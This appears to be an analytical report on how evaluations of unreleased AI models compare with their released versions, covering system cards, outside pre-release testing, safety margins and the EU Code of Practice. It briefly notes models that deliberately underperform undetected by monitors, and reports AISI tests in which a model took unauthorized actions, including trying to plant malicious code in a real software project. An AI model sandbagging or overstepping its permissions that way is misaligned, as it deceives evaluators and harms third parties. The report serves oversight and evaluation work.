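Testing a released model on only the 372 successes would exaggerate the gap. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of 4,000 equally hard problems. It will solve about 400 of them, and an identical copy that tries those 400 will solve only about 40. Real problems vary in difficulty, so a copy would do better, but it would still appear weaker than the original. A fair test would give both models all 4,000 problems. Because the solutions are now public, it would also need a released model that hasn't trained on them and can't look them up.

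*Recently solved problems*

The same selection effect applies to *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026), which tested seven released models on 40 problems that people or AI systems had recently solved. None of the problems came from the October release. Each model had three hours per problem and no web access, and had to write its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

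GPT-6.1 Sol did best, solving 7 of the 40 problems. OpenAI's models had supplied the main ideas for 21 of the original solutions, and Sol solved at most three of those 21. The gap is large, but the problems were included because someone had solved them, and some of the original solvers may have used public models with more attempts or human help. Yao and colleagues also did not test Astra, a larger model than Sol.

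The experiment shows that a released model can do more than it does by default. Sol and two other models usually stopped within minutes, and Sol solved two problems. When Yao and colleagues kept resuming the session until the time ran out, Sol solved seven. Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from solving none to solving four. An internal team that keeps its agents working for hours could therefore get better results from the same weights.

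### How long the public waits

The time between the first public evidence of an internal model and its release has varied from weeks to months. These are the clearest cases:

| Internal result | Release | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, December 20, 2024 | o3, April 16, 2025 | 117 days |
| Ten math results from an internal Astra, by August 1, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, early September 2026 | About five weeks |
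| Math results from a later internal model, October 6, 2026 | OpenAI was still working on it that day | Unknown |

The wait given for o3 is in one sense too short, because the public never received the version that ARC Prize had tested. For Astra, the dates come from Willison (2026), who wrote about the ten results on August 1, and Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), which reported the release in the week of September 8. The ten results took at most about $2,000 worth of tokens per problem, at an earlier model's prices. Willison noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried without success.

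In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi writes that OpenAI called the internal version of Astra "our next major model". The released model was therefore probably closely related to the internal version, but could have had more training or different safeguards.

These waits start with an announcement, so each is a lower bound on how long the developer had the model before the public did. In February 2026, OpenAI's First Proof model solved two problems early in its training and at least three more as training continued. A developer can therefore get useful results from a checkpoint long before it has a finished model to announce. The wait may also differ for less impressive abilities, which developers rarely announce before release.

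### When the released version is better

Internal versions aren't always stronger than released ones. An internal version can be an earlier checkpoint, a specialist model, or a finished model with more compute than the public can buy, and only the last is likely to be better at nearly everything. Apertus 8B's average score rose at every stage after its first fine-tuning, and Reflection's released model Beam beat its internal programming specialist on SWE-Bench Pro.

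o3 itself improved in one respect. The preview could read only text, so the released model could answer questions about photographs and charts that the preview couldn't even receive. Someone who used o3 mainly for such questions gained from the changes that came between December and April, whatever happened to its score on ARC-AGI-1.

### The pairs side by side

The figures are percentages unless the table says otherwise:

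| Pair and test | Internal version | Released version | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7 to 87.5 | 41 to 53 | Weights, compute, product tuning and practice on similar tasks; same test set |
| o3, FrontierMath | More than 25 | About 10 | Weights and probably compute; possibly the scaffold and problem set |
| Gemini Deep Think, 2025 olympiad | 83 | 61 | Model version and graders; possibly training, compute and instructions; same problems |
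| Llama 4 Maverick, LMArena | 2nd place | 32nd place | Weights, which Meta had tuned for conversation in one version |
| GPT-4, drawings of a unicorn | Better, according to Bubeck | Worse | Safety training and possibly other training; no scores |
| OpenAI model and public models, First Proof in February 2026 | At least 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 | Weights, human help and selection of attempts; same problems |
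| OpenAI models and GPT-6 Astra, qtBench | 10 of 29 | 0 of 29 | Scaffold and grading; probably weights and compute; same problems |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Terminal-Bench | 88.0 | 84.3 | Safeguards only |
| Beam's programming specialist and Beam, SWE-Bench Pro | 62.2 | 67.1 | Weights, after Reflection combined two specialists |

These pairs are a very selective sample, so their average would be a poor estimate of the usual gap. Developers choose which internal results to announce and have little reason to announce ordinary ones. Outsiders are most likely to retest a model when its score was surprising, and journalists are most likely to report the retest when the released version does worse.

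The comparisons also cover a narrow range. Five of the nine pairs involve OpenAI, and most of the tests cover mathematics, puzzles or programming, where a program or an expert can check the answer and extra attempts are especially useful. The gaps could be much smaller in translation or everyday writing, where a thousand attempts help less. They could be larger in some dangerous fields, because developers restrict what the public can do with the released models.

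## How to read an evaluation of an unreleased model

Readers use an internal model's published score to estimate what users will get, and a released model's score to estimate the best its developer has. A missing detail, such as the number of attempts per problem, can make the first estimate too high and the second too low. Suppose a developer lets an internal model try each math problem 1,000 times. If the announcement leaves this out, customers will expect too much from the product. If an outsider then tests the product with one attempt per problem, the score will understate what the developer can do with the same weights.

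Eight questions cover most of the differences. The table shows how each conclusion usually goes wrong when a reader doesn't know the answer:

| Question | Internal score, read as what users will get | Released model's score, read as what the developer has |
|---|---|---|
| Which checkpoint? | Too low if later training added ability, too high if it cost ability | Too low if the developer has a newer model |
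| Which safeguards? | Too high in restricted subjects | Too low in those subjects |
| How much test-time compute? | Too high | Too low |
| Which scaffold? | Too high, unless the product has better tools | Too low |
| How many samples, and how did the testers choose among them? | Too high if they kept the best | Too low if the developer can draw many more |
| Which items? | Too high if the developer picked them or trained on similar ones | Too low if the test is nearly solved and can't show a lead |
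| Who ran it? | Too high if the developer published only its good results | Too low if outsiders had little time or access |
| What changed afterwards? | Could be either | Too low if the developer has since improved its methods |

Underestimating a dangerous ability is usually a more serious mistake than overestimating it, so a reader of a safety test should look for anything that limited the model's performance. In a product announcement, the reader should look for help the model received.

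### Recent system cards

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows why it can be hard to tell which checkpoint a result belongs to. Anthropic's summary of the risk evaluations says they all used the final snapshot, but according to the biology section, several scores came from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. Experts who probed the model for help with weapons generally used the earlier snapshot too. They found few original ideas and poor calibration, which Anthropic cites among its reasons for placing the model below its threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic also says that some of these weaknesses may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version. If so, the expert tests made the released model look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the final model and still considered the results relevant, with modestly less confidence.

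Safeguards are easier to check, because recent cards usually describe them. The tests of harmful requests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) leave out the safeguards around the model, so the results describe the weights, not the product. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell below its threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Neither statement describes what Fable 5 would do for an ordinary user.

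A token budget doesn't show how much test-time compute a model used. On CoBench, an internal test in which models diagnose past engineering problems at Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, although Anthropic's staff found it somewhat more useful for such work. Mythos 5.1 tended to run shorter investigations with the same budget, which may explain its lower score. Anthropic doesn't think this changed the score much, but readers can judge such effects only if a report gives the number of tokens used as well as the budget.

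A model's scaffold can change after testing. OpenAI published Astra's card on September 3, 2026, and on September 29 added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. The launch results don't show what the same weights can do in these agents.

The number of attempts matters for safeguards as well as abilities. OpenAI counts a defense as successful only if the model gives no unsafe help in any of n attacks, and it reports how the success rate changes as n grows. A model that withstands 99% of independent attacks would withstand 100 in a row only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). A card that gave only the 99% would make the model look much safer than it is against an attacker who keeps trying.

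Even small changes to a test can affect comparisons. Anthropic updated its version of a virology test so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, but 0.55 and 0.59 on the new one, which reversed their order. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on the HealthBench medical tests 19 days after publishing them because it had set up the tests wrongly. A reader who compares two cards should check that the test is the same and look for later corrections.

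A low score can also come from a model that deliberately underperforms, which monitors of its reasoning may not detect.

### Outside tests before release

METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do, tests models for several developers. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also considered trends among earlier models and ran a few tests of its own during 10 business days of API access, with the model's reasoning visible. METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 was probably more capable than public models but probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks.

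METR's evaluation is only partly an independent measurement, because it also relies on METR's own interpretation of Anthropic's evidence. If Anthropic used too little test-time compute in its benchmarks, METR's estimate could be too low for the same reason. METR also used a source it could not disclose to become more confident about the upper limit of the model's abilities, and outsiders can't judge how much that source adds. METR thought Anthropic might have trained its models on tasks similar to one of the tests, a contest to train a small language model quickly. If so, the high score on that test would overstate the model's general research ability.

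The timing matters more for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated November 9. That day, METR (2026) published observations dating from September 23, almost seven weeks earlier, about a snapshot it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". METR found that the model was "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", but thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. The first finding probably still holds after further training, but the second may not. METR refers readers to a later assessment of Anthropic, for which it had much more internal information.

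Short access makes an estimate of ability more likely to be too low, because testers have less time to fix broken tools or find good prompts. In miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the periods come from public documents, which the author collected with an AI model and spot-checked. These are some of them, with METR's figure for Mythos 5.1 added:

| Model and release date | Outside tester | Time for access or testing |
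|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, with two checkpoints |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

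Many developers don't disclose how long testers had, so these cases may not be typical. The testing company Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the necessary experiments would have taken too long. A card may lack a warning from an outside tester only because the tester didn't have time to look.

Testers also depend on developers for permission to publish. METR drafted its summaries for both Mythos models, Anthropic could review and edit them, and METR approved the final text. For GPT-5, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published. Any removals by a developer would probably favor that developer, though neither arrangement shows that anything important was removed.

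The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested several Claude models before release. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reports that AISI had no such access to Mythos 5.1, the first time Anthropic had left it out. AISI had recently found unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs of cybersecurity tests, according to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, which included an attempt to plant malicious code in a real software project. AISI had turned on internet access and turned off the developer's safeguards, and said the setup did not reflect commercial use. The result is therefore good evidence of what the weights can do, but a poor estimate of how often customers would see such behavior.

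The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the Commerce Department. The department says CAISI has completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that developers often give CAISI versions with fewer safeguards or none. CAISI's results from these versions should be read the same way as AISI's.

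### A score of 38% and a threshold of 50%

An invented example shows how much the unanswered questions can matter. A near-final checkpoint solves 76 of 200 dangerous-capability tasks, or 38%, and the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards at 50%. The standard error is

√(0.38 × 0.62 / 200) = 3.4 points

The score is 12 points, or 3.5 standard errors, below the threshold. If the model's true success rate were 50%, a score this low would occur less than once in 1,000 tests. Sampling error alone is therefore unlikely to hide a true success rate above the threshold.

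Other differences could easily add 12 points:

- **Refusals.** If the model refused 48 tasks, it solved exactly half of the 152 it attempted.
- **Attempts.** If all the tasks are equally hard, a second attempt raises the share solved at least once from 38% to 62%. If the model always solves the same 76 tasks and never the others, a second attempt adds nothing.
- **Scaffold.** In Qin and colleagues' tests, changing the agent software raised one model's success rate by 11 points.
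- **Later training.** Post-trained agents did much better than their base models in the same study, though a near-final checkpoint has less training still to come.

The developer could deal with this by leaving a safety margin. Suppose its records show that the last weeks of training have added up to 6 points to earlier models, and better elicitation up to 8. Sampling error needs another 5.6 points, which is 1.645 standard errors, the usual allowance for a one-sided 95% bound. The cautious estimate is then

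38 + 6 + 8 + 5.6 = 57.6%

This is over the threshold, so the developer can't clear the model based on this test. With the same margin, a near-final checkpoint would have to score about 30% or less to be cleared. Adding the largest past gains together is pessimistic, since they may not both happen again, but a new model could also gain more than any earlier one.

A retest would replace most of the guesswork. The developer should run the final weights, without refusals, on the same 200 tasks. It should use its best scaffold and as much compute as a serious attacker could afford, and the policy should fix the number of attempts in advance. What follows depends on the score:

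| Score on the retest | Upper 95% bound | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 41% | 46.7% | Below the threshold, with 3.3 points left for better elicitation after release |
| 46% | 51.8% | Not settled; the same score on about 425 tasks would bring the bound just below 50% |
| 52% | 57.8% | Treat the threshold as crossed |

The developer could also apply the stronger safeguards without waiting for a clear answer. Anthropic, for example, finds it hard to say whether its models have crossed the threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, so it treats them as if they had.

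### When a result carries over

A developer can apply a test result to another version of a model without retesting if none of the differences between the versions could change the result. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it reasoned that the model's alignment would be similar to Mythos 5's because the underlying model was the same. That reasoning is sound for answers from those weights, but not for conversations that the safeguards pass to Opus 4.8, a different model.

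OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 used the safety results for its ordinary reasoning model as "strong proxies" for the Pro setting, which has the same weights but uses more parallel test-time compute. This is reasonable for a behavior such as refusing harmful requests. For a dangerous ability, the ordinary model's score is only a lower bound, because more compute could raise the score.

A stronger model that the developer has already assessed can set an upper bound for a weaker one, but only for the abilities on which the two are compared. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5, and found Opus 5 substantially worse at exploiting software flaws. Opus 5 did better on CoBench, though, so Mythos 5 couldn't serve as an upper bound for every skill.

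*The EU Code of Practice*

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, describes a way to meet them. It lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a given risk if three conditions hold:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
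2. On light benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous ability, the new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
3. No known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards would be likely to increase the risk materially.

The reference model must have gone through a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out. The developer must also know enough about how it works and have no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

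A model that qualifies doesn't need independent outside testing for that risk, but the developer still has to justify the comparison in its report to the EU's AI Office. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

These rules don't mention distillation, so a distilled student has to meet the same conditions as any other model. A developer that distills its own assessed model can easily show that it knows the teacher well, but this would be much harder for a developer that trained a student on another company's API answers, because it has never seen the teacher's weights.

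Most students would meet the benchmark condition, since they usually score below their teachers. But a student can score lower and still be easier to misuse, as happened with the distilled reasoning models that became less likely to refuse harmful requests. The third condition covers this only if the developer tests refusals as well as abilities. The first condition matters if the student's weights are public and the teacher's aren't, because users could then remove the student's refusals.

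*Retesting and margins*

Under the Code, a developer must update its assessment when a change could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. Examples include further post-training, new tools and more test-time compute. If the change is deliberate, the developer must finish the new assessment before the changed model reaches the market. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

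The Code also requires a safety margin that accounts for later improvements and for tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability, but it doesn't specify the margin's size. In the invented example, a developer could comply with a margin of 5 points or 20, as long as it could justify the choice. Under the Code, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks and testing methods. None of the periods in the table of outside tests clearly reaches that.

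Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy leaves the company room for judgment. Anthropic generally tests several snapshots during training, then assesses risk from the release candidate's abilities and the trend across snapshots. It may omit resource-intensive studies, such as trials of how much a model helps people, for models that don't advance the frontier. For Mythos 5.1, it also skipped a set of automated AI research tasks because recent models had already beaten the best human results on many of them. Anthropic would have learned little from repeating those tasks, but without them its assessment relies more on staff impressions and METR's small number of tests.

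### For and against reusing results

Testing every version in full would use up scarce time. AISI had three working days for Opus 4.6, and repeating its work for each cheaper or slightly updated copy would leave even less time for the models most likely to be dangerous. Many changes, such as a lower price or a stricter filter, can't make the weights more capable. Expert studies are also slow, so requiring them for every small update could delay safety fixes.

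The main argument against reuse is that small changes add up. Suppose a developer releases five updates, compares each only with the one before, and each scores 2 points higher on a dangerous-capability test of 200 tasks. Each gain would be hard to tell from chance, but the fifth update would score 10 points above the original. Comparing every version with the same fully assessed model would reveal the total gain. The Code's requirements for reference models help, but a model that was on the market before the Code can serve as a reference even if it never had a full assessment.

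Cheap automated tests can miss an improvement that appears only in long tasks or with better tools. Reusing an earlier evaluation is therefore most defensible when the developer repeats these tests on every version and saves expert studies for versions that score higher, or have more training, tools or compute, than the version already assessed. A change that affects refusals needs a new test even if the model's abilities stay the same.

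Neither approach helps with models that are never released. Anthropic's August risk report discusses two internal models, Model 1 and Model 2, that the company doesn't plan to release. OpenAI already had a newer model when it released GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, an essay on the launch. A test at release can't show how capable such models are, however well the tester answers the eight questions.

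METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that regularly assessing a whole company is a more promising way to judge the risk of misaligned AI than testing one model at its release. METR's first attempt at such an assessment also showed the limits of a voluntary process. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) calls for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to the assessor and the public. A reader of the report pointed out in a comment that companies could leave the process at any time without anyone outside knowing. Until such assessments are routine, a released model's score is best read as a lower bound on the capability of its developer's best model.
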